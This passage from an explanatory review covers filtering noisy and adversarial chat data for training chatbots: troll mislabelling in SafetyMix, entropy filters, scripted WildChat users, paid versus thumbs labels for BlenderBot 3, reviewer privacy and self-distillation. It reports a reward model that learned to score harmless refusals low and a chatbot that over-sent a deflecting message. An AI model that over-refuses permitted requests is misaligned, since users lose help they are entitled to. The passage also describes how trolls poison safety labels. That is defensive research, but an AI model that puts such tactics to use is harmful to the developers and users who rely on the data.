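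|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4 | 31 | 16 | 21 | 21 |
| Per-example removal | 5 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 31 |
| Per-user removal | 6 | 23 | 13 | 20 | 38 |
| Combined removal | 5 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 28 |
| Soft trust score | 4 | 15 | 9 | 17 | 30 |
| Perfect removal | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Against label-flippers, per-example removal cut the error from 31% to 19%, and the combined method cut it to 12%. Perfect removal, which uses the known answers to drop every wrong label, cut it to 8%. The error stayed above 4% because the classifier had fewer messages to learn from.

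The number of messages left matters as well as the accuracy of their labels. Judging from the reported precision and recall, the combined method dropped about 123 of the 200 messages, 57 of which had correct labels, and left 77, about 14 of them still wrong. The soft score dropped about 146 and left 54, about 4 of them wrong. These figures are rough because they come from averages over several runs, but the soft score seems to have produced cleaner data and a worse classifier, probably because it removed too much.

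When all the data came from helpers, four of the six automatic methods that Ju and colleagues tested raised the error from 4% to 5% or 6%, because they misclassified some honest labels as trolling. This loss is small compared with the possible gain, but a developer with few trolls would incur it every time they filtered.

The filters failed against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, users who submit only unsafe messages, worded to be hard to classify, and mark them all as safe. Five of the six automatic methods did worse than the unfiltered 21%. The sixth, which trains on a blend of the users' labels and the model's own predictions, equaled it.

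Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the difficulty is that the data contains no correctly labelled messages of this kind, so the checking classifiers learn the trolls' labels and agree with them. Per-example removal found only 12% of the wrong labels, and 71% of the examples it dropped were correctly labelled. The result for per-user removal is harder to explain, because it caught 63% of the wrong labels with no false alarms but had the highest error rate of all, at 38%.

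### A check on real messages

SafetyMix uses simulated trolls, so Ju and colleagues also tried two of the methods on 527 messages that members of the public had sent to BlenderBot 3. Three crowdworkers judged whether each message was a good response, and the majority verdict served as the correct answer. Because the users had not labelled anything, the researchers used an existing safety classifier's estimate that a message was safe as the trust in that message.

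Judging each message alongside the user's other messages detected bad messages more accurately than judging it alone, for several values of α. This supports the idea that trolls send bad messages repeatedly. Xu and colleagues later used that idea when they cleaned data for the next version of the chatbot. But the experiment measured only detection, and nobody trained a chatbot on the filtered messages to see whether it improved.

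The safety classifier also could not directly detect many of the poor messages, such as a polite message that ignores the question. In the BlenderBot 3 data, only 42% of the poor messages were rude or inappropriate, and the rest were off-topic, nonsensical or bad in some other way. Rude messages made up about 13% of all human turns, so SafetyMix, where half of the users are trolls, probably exaggerates both the damage from bad messages and the benefit of filtering them.

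### Removing replies that fit anywhere

A reply can be harmless and still make a chatbot worse if it appears everywhere. "I don't know" is an acceptable answer to thousands of questions, so a model that imitates human turns learns to rely on it. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, proposed a way to find such replies without human labels. For each reply, their software lists the messages that come before it and calculates the entropy, a measure of how varied they are:

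entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of the reply's appearances that follow a particular message. If a reply always follows the same message, its entropy is 0. If it appears four times, after four different messages, each p is a quarter and the entropy is 2. The same formula can measure how varied the replies to a message are. This entropy is high for "What did you do today?", which has many answers, and low for "What color is the sky?"

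Csaky and colleagues tested the method on DailyDialog, a collection of 90,000 messages from everyday conversations. About 87% of the messages had an entropy of 0. Dropping the replies with an entropy above 1 removed 7% of the training pairs. The researchers trained one model on the remaining pairs and another on all the pairs, and the first did better on 16 of 17 automatic measures. Its replies averaged 10.9 words, compared with 8.6 for the other model and 14.1 for humans. When a test message mentioned a starting salary, the model trained on all the pairs gave advice on finding a job, while the model trained on filtered data replied that it was very interested in the position.

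Dropping messages with many possible answers helped less than dropping bland replies. Grouping similar messages before measuring entropy did not help, because the groups were sometimes wrong.

The evidence that filtering improves conversation is fairly weak, because nobody rated the replies and the automatic measures are unreliable. The filter's benefits were smaller on a collection of Twitter conversations, where replies picked at random scored higher than the model's own on some measures. Filtering also increased the model's average reply on this collection from 20.6 to 29 words, although people's replies averaged only 14.

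An entropy filter also misses most of the faults that crowdworkers and trolls introduce. A misspelled or off-topic reply is usually unique, so its entropy is 0 and the filter keeps it. The filter finds only replies that many people repeat, which may explain why it helped while dropping low-scoring conversations from the fantasy game did not. A model can learn something about the context of a dull but unusual message, whereas repeated copies of "I don't know" mainly make that answer more likely everywhere.

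### Scripts and templates in assistants' logs

Repetition is an even bigger problem in the records of today's assistants, because some of the users are programs. Naous and colleagues found one prompt template, with small changes each time, in as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations. The problem was worse in a larger release of WildChat. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that, after exact duplicates had been removed, a filter for repeated seven-word sequences cut the English conversations from 1,016,665 to 247,830.

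*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes a set of rules that removes every conversation mentioning any of four characters from a video game, to exclude one prolific user. One of the characters is called Monika, so the rules may well remove conversations about real people with that name.

Other filters look at each user's whole history, as Ju and colleagues recommended. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) describes grouping WildChat conversations by disguised IP address and searching each group for repeated blocks of 120 characters, which identified 5,777 accounts as scripted. A language model then scored the remaining active users on whether they treated the chatbot as a personal assistant or as something to program or attack, and the researchers excluded low scorers.

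These projects study or imitate human users, so a scripted message is no use to them even if well written. But a developer training an assistant to answer requests might reasonably keep one copy of each template.

### Judging a request by the answers it gets

For SafetyMix, Ju and colleagues further trained a small pre-trained model on labels from the same mix of helpers and trolls that it had to check. Newer filters use large language models and reward models trained on other data. *R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses them to judge users' requests by the answers those requests produce. A model answers each request 64 times, and a reward model picks out the best and worst answers. The filter drops the request if the worst answer is short, bad or much worse than the best, because the request was probably unclear.

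Yu and colleagues applied this to 20,000 WildChat requests and kept 4,538. They then trained a small Llama model from Meta to prefer the best answer over the worst. Their main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of an OpenAI model. After an adjustment for answer length, the chatbot won 57.8% of the comparisons, against 48.4% when trained on all 20,000 requests. A larger Llama model improved from 54.3% to 67.7%.

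Using a powerful judge does not guarantee that a filter will work. Yu and colleagues tested seven alternatives, and six of them did worse on AlpacaEval 2 than no filter at all. One of the six, asking a very large language model whether each request was useful, scored 45.5%. But most of the alternatives improved results on two other tests, so the ranking depends partly on the test.

The researchers' own filter also removed every request they had identified as unsafe, because refusals tend to be short and receive low scores. This left the model without examples of how to refuse such requests, and the researchers did not test the finished model's safety.

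*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence for filtering assistants' logs. When a WildChat user asked for a change, a model rewrote its previous answer, and the researchers trained it to prefer the new version. Training on all the rewrites improved the model by 2.5 points on a test based on individual users' preferences and by 3.3 points on standard tests. Dropping rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, and then applying the filter from Yu and colleagues, raised these gains to 23.4 and 17.7 points.

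Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy user messages. But the filter judged text that a model had written, so part of the gain must come from discarding bad rewrites, including some that followed sensible requests. Even the weaker version was trained on partly cleaned data, because the researchers had already dropped users with more than 100 conversations, who often turned out to be programs, and had used a language model to select people who gave meaningful feedback.

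Developers do not always need to remove so much data. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on an open language model, describes filtering the worked answers used in training. For most of those answers, each filter removed at most 1%. Other models wrote most of the text, so that part contained no writing from careless users to filter out.

### When a few hundred errors matter

The damage bad examples do isn't always proportional to their share of the data. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 WildChat replies, using each user's next message to judge the reply before it. A language model sorted these messages by how satisfied the user seemed, and the researchers left out those that gave no clear sign.

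People often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, so the researchers had a language model find these complaints and correct their labels. It found only 572, about 0.3% of the data. Without this correction, the reward model's accuracy at preferring a refusal over a dangerous answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer over a refusal when the request was harmless rose from 72% to 97%, because it had learned to score all refusals lower. The correction therefore made the reward model safer but also made it favor refusals too often.

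A filter that flags only unusual messages would probably have missed these complaints, since each is a normal reaction from a disappointed user. The researchers found them because they already knew what kind of error to look for. Reducing a reaction to one score can hide other problems too. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) describes feedback in chat logs as often composite, meaning a single message can contain several judgements.

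### How much software can know about a user

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version of Ju and colleagues' idea of trusting some people more than others. Its data are comparisons in which several people chose the better of two answers. The software guesses the correct choice in each comparison, uses the guesses to estimate how reliable each person is, then uses those estimates to improve the guesses, repeating these steps until the results settle. It leaves out comparisons that look like ties, and gives more weight in training to those on which reliable people agree.

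In one set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, the share treated as ties rose from 12% to 29%. Training a Llama model this way raised its AlpacaEval 2 result from 35.6% to 38.3%, a modest but statistically significant gain. Another model's result on a harder test fell slightly.

Huang and colleagues also found that most of the people with the lowest reliability scores had judged too few comparisons for a stable estimate. Public chatbots have many more users with this little data. WildChat had 92,557 users after scripted accounts were removed, but only 16,573 of them had at least three conversations and more than 15 messages. A trust score for the other 82% would be based on little data, and a troll could stay in that group by using a new address for each attack.

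## The case for paying people to judge the data

An automatic filter is trained on people's judgements, and it repeats their mistakes. Most of Ju and colleagues' filters did this when trolls had mislabelled every difficult message. Xu and colleagues therefore paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the messages from BlenderBot 3, and used a reward model trained on those judgements to assess the millions of messages that nobody had time to read.

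### Who talked to BlenderBot 3

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. The chatbot had 175 billion parameters, searched the web and kept notes on what each person told it. The site eventually collected more than 353,000 conversations. The experiments used about 227,000 of them, from the first three and a half months.

A safety classifier flagged offensive messages during the deployment. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary. About 60,000 conversations counted as adversarial. The table shows the crowdworkers' majority verdicts on the sampled messages.

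| | All conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot turns rated good | 83.1% | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Human turns rated good | 66.3% | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Human turns rated inappropriate | 10.3% | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Human turns that ignored the bot's last message | 10.7% | 9.1% | 14.4% |

The bot did better than the people it talked to, even in standard conversations. In the self-feeding chatbot and the fantasy game, the human turns had been better data than the bot's. Bots had improved a great deal by 2022, and the rating task may also have put users at a disadvantage, because someone who abruptly changes the subject to test the bot is using the site sensibly but writing a poor reply.

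The quality of the human turns also depended on how people had found the site. In a small trial before the launch, the researchers recruited users through advertisements, and adversarial conversations were much rarer. After the launch attracted press coverage, many visitors wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Meta and its chief executive.

### How often users' thumbs matched the paid verdicts

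Nearly a third of users clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at least once, but their clicks covered only about 4% of the bot's messages. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge several thousand of the same messages.

| User's reaction | Bot turns | Rated good by crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| No reaction | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down: other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |
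| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |

Users and paid raters agreed on about 70% of the clicks, including 90% of the thumbs-up but only 51% of the thumbs-down. A thumbs-up still adds little information, because the raters approved of 82.5% of the messages that had no reaction. A thumbs-down nearly triples the chance that raters will find the message bad, from 17.5% to 51%.

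Users were not necessarily wrong when the raters disagreed with them, because they knew what they wanted from the bot and the raters saw only the text. The researchers took the high rate of disagreement as a sign that people find conversational replies hard to judge. They also concluded that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was sincere, since the raters approved of 80.9% of the replies that those users liked. Training on sincere ratings can still go wrong. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training.

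### Two thousand paid labels against 80,000 thumbs

Xu and colleagues trained several reward models on different labels, using 94,428 thumbs from users and 22,928 paid labels. For the second row of the table, they first applied per-user removal to the thumbs. The middle column shows how often each reward model's output matched the paid raters' verdicts. The last column shows how well each model distinguished safe messages from unsafe ones on an older public test.

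| Source of labels | Accuracy on good and bad messages | Accuracy on safe and unsafe messages |
|---|---|---|
| Users' thumbs | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' thumbs, unreliable users removed | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Paid labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Paid labels and cleaned thumbs | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Paid labels, thumbs and public safety data | 87.5% | 98.2% |

A reward model trained on 1,931 paid labels reached 82.5% accuracy, against 80.7% for one trained on about 80,000 thumbs ratings. Combining the two sets raised accuracy to 83.8%. With 7,724 paid labels, accuracy was 87.1% and adding the thumbs ratings no longer helped. Another 11,600 labels raised it only to 88.8%. Each label usually combined three people's verdicts, so the first 1,931 represent nearly 6,000 individual judgements, still a small fraction of the number of thumbs ratings.

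However, the test favours the paid labels. Its correct answers came from crowdworkers doing the same task as those who labelled the training data, and the researchers kept only messages on which all three crowdworkers agreed. The test presumably also included human turns, which users could not rate. The comparison therefore measures how well a model predicts paid raters' opinions. If users want something different from a chatbot, their ratings may be more useful than these figures suggest.

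New labels made a larger difference to the safety classifier, which had been trained on public data sets written mostly by crowdworkers. Its F1 score for finding unsafe replies from the deployment was 51.4, and it rose to 98.4 after the researchers retrained it with paid labels from the deployment. The comparison understates how well the old classifier worked, because it had already screened every reply and the unsafe ones left in the records were those it had missed. But those misses are also the best argument for human review, because a filter cannot find its own misses and a developer who relies on it alone will never learn what they are.

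### Training the chatbot on judged replies

Xu and colleagues next compared ways of using the conversations to train a smaller chatbot, with 3 billion adjustable values. They trained the model to imitate the good replies and used a method called the Cringe loss on the bad ones. At each word of a bad reply, the software picks another word to which the model gives a high probability in that position, and trains the model to make that word more likely than the one in the bad reply. The model learns to avoid bad replies without anyone having to write better ones.

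Two reward models sorted the replies into good and bad. One was trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The other, called the fuller judge here, was the model in the last row of the previous table. The fuller judge also scored the finished chatbots by estimating what share of their replies were good. The researchers also calculated word-level F1 against replies written by members of the research lab.

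| Training data | Fuller judge's score | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| With more public dialogue data | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| With all human turns | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| With all bot turns | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| With only the bot turns that users rated | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| With bot turns sorted by the judge trained on thumbs | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| With only the bot turns the fuller judge rated good | 90.3% | 16.64 |
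| With bot turns sorted by the fuller judge | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, after two rounds | 94.5% | 17.76 |

Rows from the third down also include the extra public data. In the second round, the improved chatbot wrote new replies, the judge sorted them, and the researchers trained on those too.

Training on the human turns lowered both scores, although human turns had been the best training data available in the fantasy game. A third of the human turns in this dataset were bad, and the test required replies that suited the bot's side of the conversation.

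Selection raised the judge's scores a lot, but those scores probably overstate the gains, because the fuller judge both chose the training examples and marked the results. Training pushes a chatbot towards whatever its judge rates highly, including replies it overrates. The second round raised the judge's score by 4.1 points and F1 by only 0.28. Across all the models the researchers trained, the two measures generally rose together, so the gains were probably still real.

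The results for filtering also differ when measured by F1. Training on all the bot turns produced an F1 of 16.63, and training only on those the fuller judge had approved produced 16.64, so removing the bad replies made almost no difference. Removing the worst conversations did not help in the fantasy game either. F1 rose to 17.48 only when the researchers kept the bad replies and trained the model to avoid them. However, F1 is a crude measure, and the researchers gave no margins of error.

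The paid labels added surprisingly little at this stage. The fuller judge was 6.8 points more accurate than the judge trained on thumbs, but the chatbot it trained scored only 0.9 points higher, even though the fuller judge did the scoring. Over millions of replies, many of the weaker judge's errors probably cancelled out. The paid labels look more valuable when measured by F1. Compared with the model given only the extra public data, the judge trained on thumbs raised F1 by 0.49 and the fuller judge raised it by 1.19. Some of that advantage may come from the public safety data, which only the fuller judge was trained on.

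Having a judge mattered more than who had trained it, at least by the judge's score. Training directly on the messages that users had rated gave a score of 85.1% and an F1 below the original model's. A reward model trained on the same ratings could label every bot turn, not just the 4% that users had rated, and using it raised the score to 89.5%.

### The finished chatbot

Xu and colleagues then applied the method to the full-size chatbot in three rounds and called the result BlenderBot 3x. They kept intervening by hand. They studied the errors, found that the reward model was missing repeated phrases and faulty punctuation, and wrote rules to catch them. They also began to ignore the reward model's outputs when its confidence was below 80%.

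Crowdworkers judged replies to 213 conversations that the reward model had not been trained on. They rated 85.3% of the original chatbot's replies good, and 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after the first, second and third rounds. The share of nonsensical replies rose from 4.6% to 6.0% after the first round, then fell to 2.5% after the third. Visitors to the public site also preferred the new version, giving a thumbs-up to 3.47% of its messages, compared with 2.12% for the old one, and a thumbs-down to 1.40%, compared with 1.63%.

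These results are stronger evidence than the reward model's scores because people read the new replies. The crowdworkers applied the same standard used to train the judge, but the public's thumbs ratings are consistent with theirs. Neither result shows what the paid labels contributed, because the researchers did not build a full-size chatbot with a judge trained only on thumbs. The gain of 9.1 points can therefore be attributed only to the whole procedure, including the hand-written rules.

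Judging replies only as good or bad also failed to make the chatbot safer. In the most hostile conversations, the small chatbot trained with the fuller judge gave safe replies 59.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the original. The researchers tried replacing each unsafe reply in the training data with one fixed message that changed the subject. The chatbot became safe but sent the message far too often, and the judge's score fell to 39.7%. They then varied the message to mention the topic, and used the Cringe loss to discourage it in harmless conversations. Safe replies rose to 99.6% with no drop in the judge's score. The labels identified the bad replies, but the researchers still had to work out what the chatbot should do instead.

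### Checking people's work as they write

Developers who hire crowdworkers can also stop bad data before it enters the collection. *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* (Urbanek, Fan and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers checked the dialogues that pairs of crowdworkers wrote to train the game's first bots. They discarded nearly half of the work from the first trial of each task, and kept revising the tasks until they were discarding less than one piece in 30.

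Before writing any dialogue, workers had to read a character and a setting and choose the one action that fitted both, and those who failed could not take part. The researchers screened people this strictly because a careless worker also wastes a good partner's work, and often the whole dialogue. They barred workers who regularly took more than two minutes to answer, even if they wrote well, because their partners lost interest.

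At the end of each dialogue, the partners could rate each other. Praise was uninformative because workers were reluctant to criticise one another, but a complaint almost always identified someone who was writing badly. The pattern was weaker among BlenderBot 3's users, whose thumbs-down ratings were more informative than their thumbs-up, although paid raters rejected about half of the thumbs-down ratings. A partner who has just spent a whole dialogue with someone has much more evidence than a rater reading one message.

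Urbanek and colleagues also read at least two dialogues by every worker, because a random sample would have consisted mostly of work by the busiest people. This caught workers who had written too little to meet a partner willing to complain about them, including some who swore or ignored their character completely. The researchers did not correct the remaining spelling mistakes because they could not always tell a mistake from a pirate's accent or a snake's extra s's.

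None of these checks work on members of the public, who will not take an entrance test before asking a chatbot a question. The checks also take staff time. Looking back, the researchers thought workers on later tasks could have rated the descriptions written in earlier ones, which would have saved the researchers some reading.

### Laboratory, crowd and volunteer dialogues

In *The Lab vs The Crowd*, Lopes, Chiyah Garcia and Hastie (2020) tested whether closely supervised data is worth the effort. Participants worked with an assistant to send robots to inspect and put out a fire on an offshore energy platform. In the laboratory, one of the researchers secretly played the assistant and participants spoke to it. Online, two crowdworkers typed to each other, with one playing the assistant. The researchers read the online dialogues and removed those in which the workers were not doing the task.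 They then trained models to choose the assistant's next move.

| Training data | Tested on | Correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 59 laboratory dialogues | Laboratory dialogues | 66.2% |
| 59 crowdworker dialogues | Crowdworker dialogues | 58.1% |
| 138 crowdworker dialogues | Crowdworker dialogues | 65.0% |
| 138 crowdworker dialogues | Laboratory dialogues | 31.7% |

Lopes and colleagues conclude that a developer needs less than half as many dialogues from the laboratory as from crowdworkers. But the laboratory dialogues were about twice as long, averaging 49 messages against 25. The 59 laboratory dialogues contain roughly 2,900 messages and the 138 crowdworker dialogues about 3,400, so the number of messages needed was nearly equal. The remaining difference may come from having a single expert play the assistant every time, because one person's habits are easier to predict than those of dozens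 of strangers. The researchers recognised this and proposed repeating the online collection with one person playing the assistant.

The last row of the table matters more. The model trained on crowdworkers' dialogues got fewer than a third of the moves right in the laboratory, where people talked aloud and the assistant gave more reports on the robots. The crowdworkers tended to hurry and skip those reports. Careful reading removed the workers who were not trying, but the remaining dialogues were still typed exchanges between people in a rush, unlike the situation the assistant was meant for.

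In *Service registration chatbot* (Molteni, Singh and colleagues, 2020), paid crowdworkers and volunteers who used the service reworded dialogue for its chatbot. The crowdworkers used a smaller and less varied vocabulary, but judges found no significant difference in clarity. Reviewers who approve messages one at a time can easily miss this lack of variety, because each message is acceptable and the monotony shows only across the whole collection.

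### Human review of users' conversations today

Meta's researchers had unusually clear permission to show BlenderBot 3's conversations to crowdworkers. Shuster and colleagues report that before chatting, every visitor had to accept terms that mentioned the release of conversations for research. A ticked box stayed on the screen throughout the chat, and people could untick it to withdraw that conversation. The terms also told users not to give personal information, and the researchers removed identifying details before any crowdworker saw the text.

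Companies with commercial chatbots also use human reviewers. Fortune (2025) calls the use of people to improve language models common industry practice. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of six American developers and found that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Businesses that pay for these services are usually exempt unless they opt in. Only Google's and OpenAI's policies discussed human review for training.

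In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared the published terms and settings of five chatbots in February 2026. All five companies reserve the right to have people read conversations.

| Chatbot | Reasons given for human review | How long the company keeps reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Improvement, safety, misuse, support | No separate period given |
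| Gemini | Improvement, safety, handling feedback | Up to 3 years |
| Claude | Safety and misuse; improvement, depending on settings and feedback | Flagged chats up to 2 years, feedback up to 5 |
| Grok | Improvement, security, legal duties | No separate period given |
| DeepSeek | Security and operations | No clear period given |

People outside the companies do much of the reading. OpenAI says it may send selected portions of users' content to service providers for data annotation, or labelling. Google (2026) says its human reviewers include trained staff from service providers. Neither company says what share of conversations people read, or whether they read them before training. Reviewers may label a small sample for a reward model, as at Meta, or check the training examples directly.

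Companies try to protect users by separating conversations from user accounts, but the text can still identify someone. King and colleagues cite an investigation in which contract workers for Meta told reporters they routinely saw identifiable information in chats. The reporters identified at least one person. Of the six developers, only Microsoft said it removed details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training.

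Deleting a chat may not withdraw it from review either. Google (2025) keeps reviewed Gemini conversations apart from users' accounts, so they remain after a user deletes their activity. In its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to remove deleted chats within 30 days, unless the user allowed training and OpenAI has already removed identifying details from the chat and separated it from the user's account.

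Rating a reply can also override a user's decision to opt out of training. Christakis found that the companies behind ChatGPT and Grok may then train on the whole conversation, which few people are likely to expect from a single click. The conversations with the most useful labels are therefore among those with the weakest consent. Christakis recommends that companies either end the practice or warn users first.

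Gemini was the only one of the five with a prominent warning not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Such warnings protect people who follow them, but they also change what reviewers read, as do opt-outs, temporary chats and the exemption for businesses. Christakis would go further and give users a sealed mode for subjects such as health, in which the developer would not train on the conversations and people could read them only in exceptional cases. A developer who adopted it would need another source of judgements about medical conversations, such as paid volunteers or doctors writing test cases. Those judgements would be subject to the same difference between staged and real use that was seen in the offshore experiment.

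## The case for changing the training method and leaving the data alone

Developers use software filters and paid judges to screen data before training because they assume the model will copy whatever gets through. Imitation training does have this effect, since it raises the probability of every word in the target text, including misspelled and mistaken ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a method that can also lower a word's probability, and that changes the model little when the user's next message has no bearing on the reply. If uninformative messages have little effect on training, developers have less reason to remove them.

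### How errors add up under imitation

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, calculated how many examples a model needs when it learns from an imperfect expert. Each word the expert writes has a small chance η of being an error. If the model imitates recorded replies, the number of examples it needs can grow roughly in proportion to

(1 − η)^(−H)

where H is the length of a reply in words. This is 1 divided by the chance that a whole reply contains no errors. If 1% of words are wrong, about 90% of ten-word replies are clean, but only about one 500-word reply in 150 is. The same error rate could therefore matter much more in an assistant's long answers than in small talk.

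The number grows far more slowly, roughly with the square of the length, if the model writes its own replies and the imperfect expert judges them word by word. Sriraman and colleagues compared this approach with imitation on school mathematics problems. Word-by-word judgement did much better when they made the expert answer erratically, but the two were close when the expert was reliable.

The proof has conditions that many chat logs would not meet. Its guarantees are strongest when errors are spread over many different words. If every error favours the same wrong word, the guarantee for errors of an unknown kind no longer holds once half of the expert's words are wrong. The proof also assumes that the model wrote the replies itself and that an expert says what each next word should be, whereas a user only reacts to the finished reply.

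### Scoring a reply in hindsight

Kleine Buening and colleagues use self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher's one advantage is that its prompt includes the user's next message.

The software takes a recorded reply and asks the model how probable each token was, given the conversation up to that point. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The software then adds the user's next message to the prompt, with the instruction "Use this to guide your answer to the user prompt", and calculates the probabilities of the same tokens again. The model does not write a new reply at any stage. Each token's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

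Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ]

Here π is the probability the model gives to a token, yᵢ is the token being scored, y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the reply before it, x is the earlier conversation and o is the user's next message. Training should make the token more likely in that context if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the score is from zero, the larger the change.

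In the earlier "YES, water is wet" example, the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The table uses invented probabilities to show how the scores work. The last two columns show what might happen if the user had asked an unrelated arithmetic question instead.

| Token | Probability without follow-up | With the complaint | Score | With an unrelated sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.77 | +0.10 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
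| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 | 0.51 | +0.02 |

The comma's score is log(0.03 / 0.60), or about −3. A comma after "YES" means more words are coming, which the complaint rules out, so training makes the comma much less likely and a full stop or the end of the message more likely. The probability of "Water" falls less because it is calculated with the comma already in place, when a longer answer is under way. Imitation would have raised the probability of all three tokens.

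### Why an unrelated message changes little

If the user's next message contains no information about the reply, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the logarithm of their ratio is close to 0 and training barely changes the token's probability. Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrated this with a user who asks for an email to a teammate and then writes "What is 27*4?" The scores stayed close to zero throughout the email. When the user instead asked for a more formal version of a draft, informal words such as "Hey" and "Just" received strongly negative scores.

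This matters because most follow-up messages express no clear opinion of the previous reply. Peng and colleagues used a language model to classify 10,000 of them from WildChat, and it labelled 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. In a sample they checked by hand, about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous reply.

Kleine Buening and colleagues noticed that unrelated messages sometimes produced slightly positive scores, especially for tokens the model had been unsure about, so a change of subject can slightly reward the previous reply. They showed this in a few illustrative conversations and did not measure the combined effect of such scores over thousands of conversations.

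Even a relevant message can reward the wrong tokens. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, studied on-policy self-distillation on tasks where the feedback was a test result or a correct answer. Under certain assumptions, a token's score measures how much the token helps predict the feedback. In one programming answer, stock phrases such as "To solve this problem efficiently" scored as highly as the choice of algorithm. Shen and colleagues reduced this effect by subtracting part of the score the teacher would give the same token for a different question.

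Their explanation does not fit complaints well. The words "water is wet" make the complaint "I said YES or NO only" predictable, so a model that treated the complaint purely as evidence would raise the probability of those words. The method lowers it because the prompt presents the complaint as guidance, so the method depends on the model's ability to read a user's reaction as an instruction about how to answer.

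### Curated and random conversations compared

Kleine Buening and colleagues did most of their training on WildFeedback, a set of about 3% of WildChat's conversations, chosen because they contain signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for revision. To find out how much this choice mattered, they trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model on 14,000 of these conversations and separately on 14,000 picked at random from WildChat, keeping all other settings the same.

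| Test | Before training | Curated set | Random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (hard mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on random conversations produced a little over half of the curated set's gain on the first two tests and almost none of it on creative writing. It made the model slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding. The researchers call the method robust, which is reasonable because training on uncurated data did no serious damage. But the curated set did better on all five tests, and the researchers see little harm in discarding most conversations when there are so many. Many of the differences are under one point, and the researchers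 gave no margins of error for these tests.

The comparison also leaves out a developer's real choice, between a small curated set and the much larger full one. Curating WildChat discards about 97% of its conversations, but Kleine Buening and colleagues tested only sets of equal size. In the fantasy game, the model learned more from better conversations when the sets were the same size, yet removing the worst ones without replacing them did not help. The same could be true of WildChat.

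Some of the gain from random conversations may have little to do with what users wrote. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a student model learned from a separate teacher's word-by-word scores, many of which were noisy. A student trained only on answers with noisy scores improved about as fast as one trained on all the answers. This seems to support using uncleaned data, but it could also mean that the student's improvement did not come from matching the teacher. Researchers could test whether users' reactions matter by pairing each chatbot reply with a user message from a different conversation. Any improvement that remained could not come from the user's reaction to that reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues report no such test.

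Results also varied between models. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval 2 after training on the curated set, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and coding. Two versions of Olmo 3 gained about one point on AlpacaEval 2. The researchers suggest that the method works best for models that interpret follow-up messages reliably, but this does not explain why Qwen3-4B gained the most on AlpacaEval 2.

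### What happens when a model copies the same replies

Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the chatbot's replies in the curated conversations. Its score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 on AlpacaEval 2, from 81.9 to 73.2 on IFEval, and from 9.0 to 3.1 on hard mathematics and coding. Self-distillation on the same conversations had raised its AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval scores.

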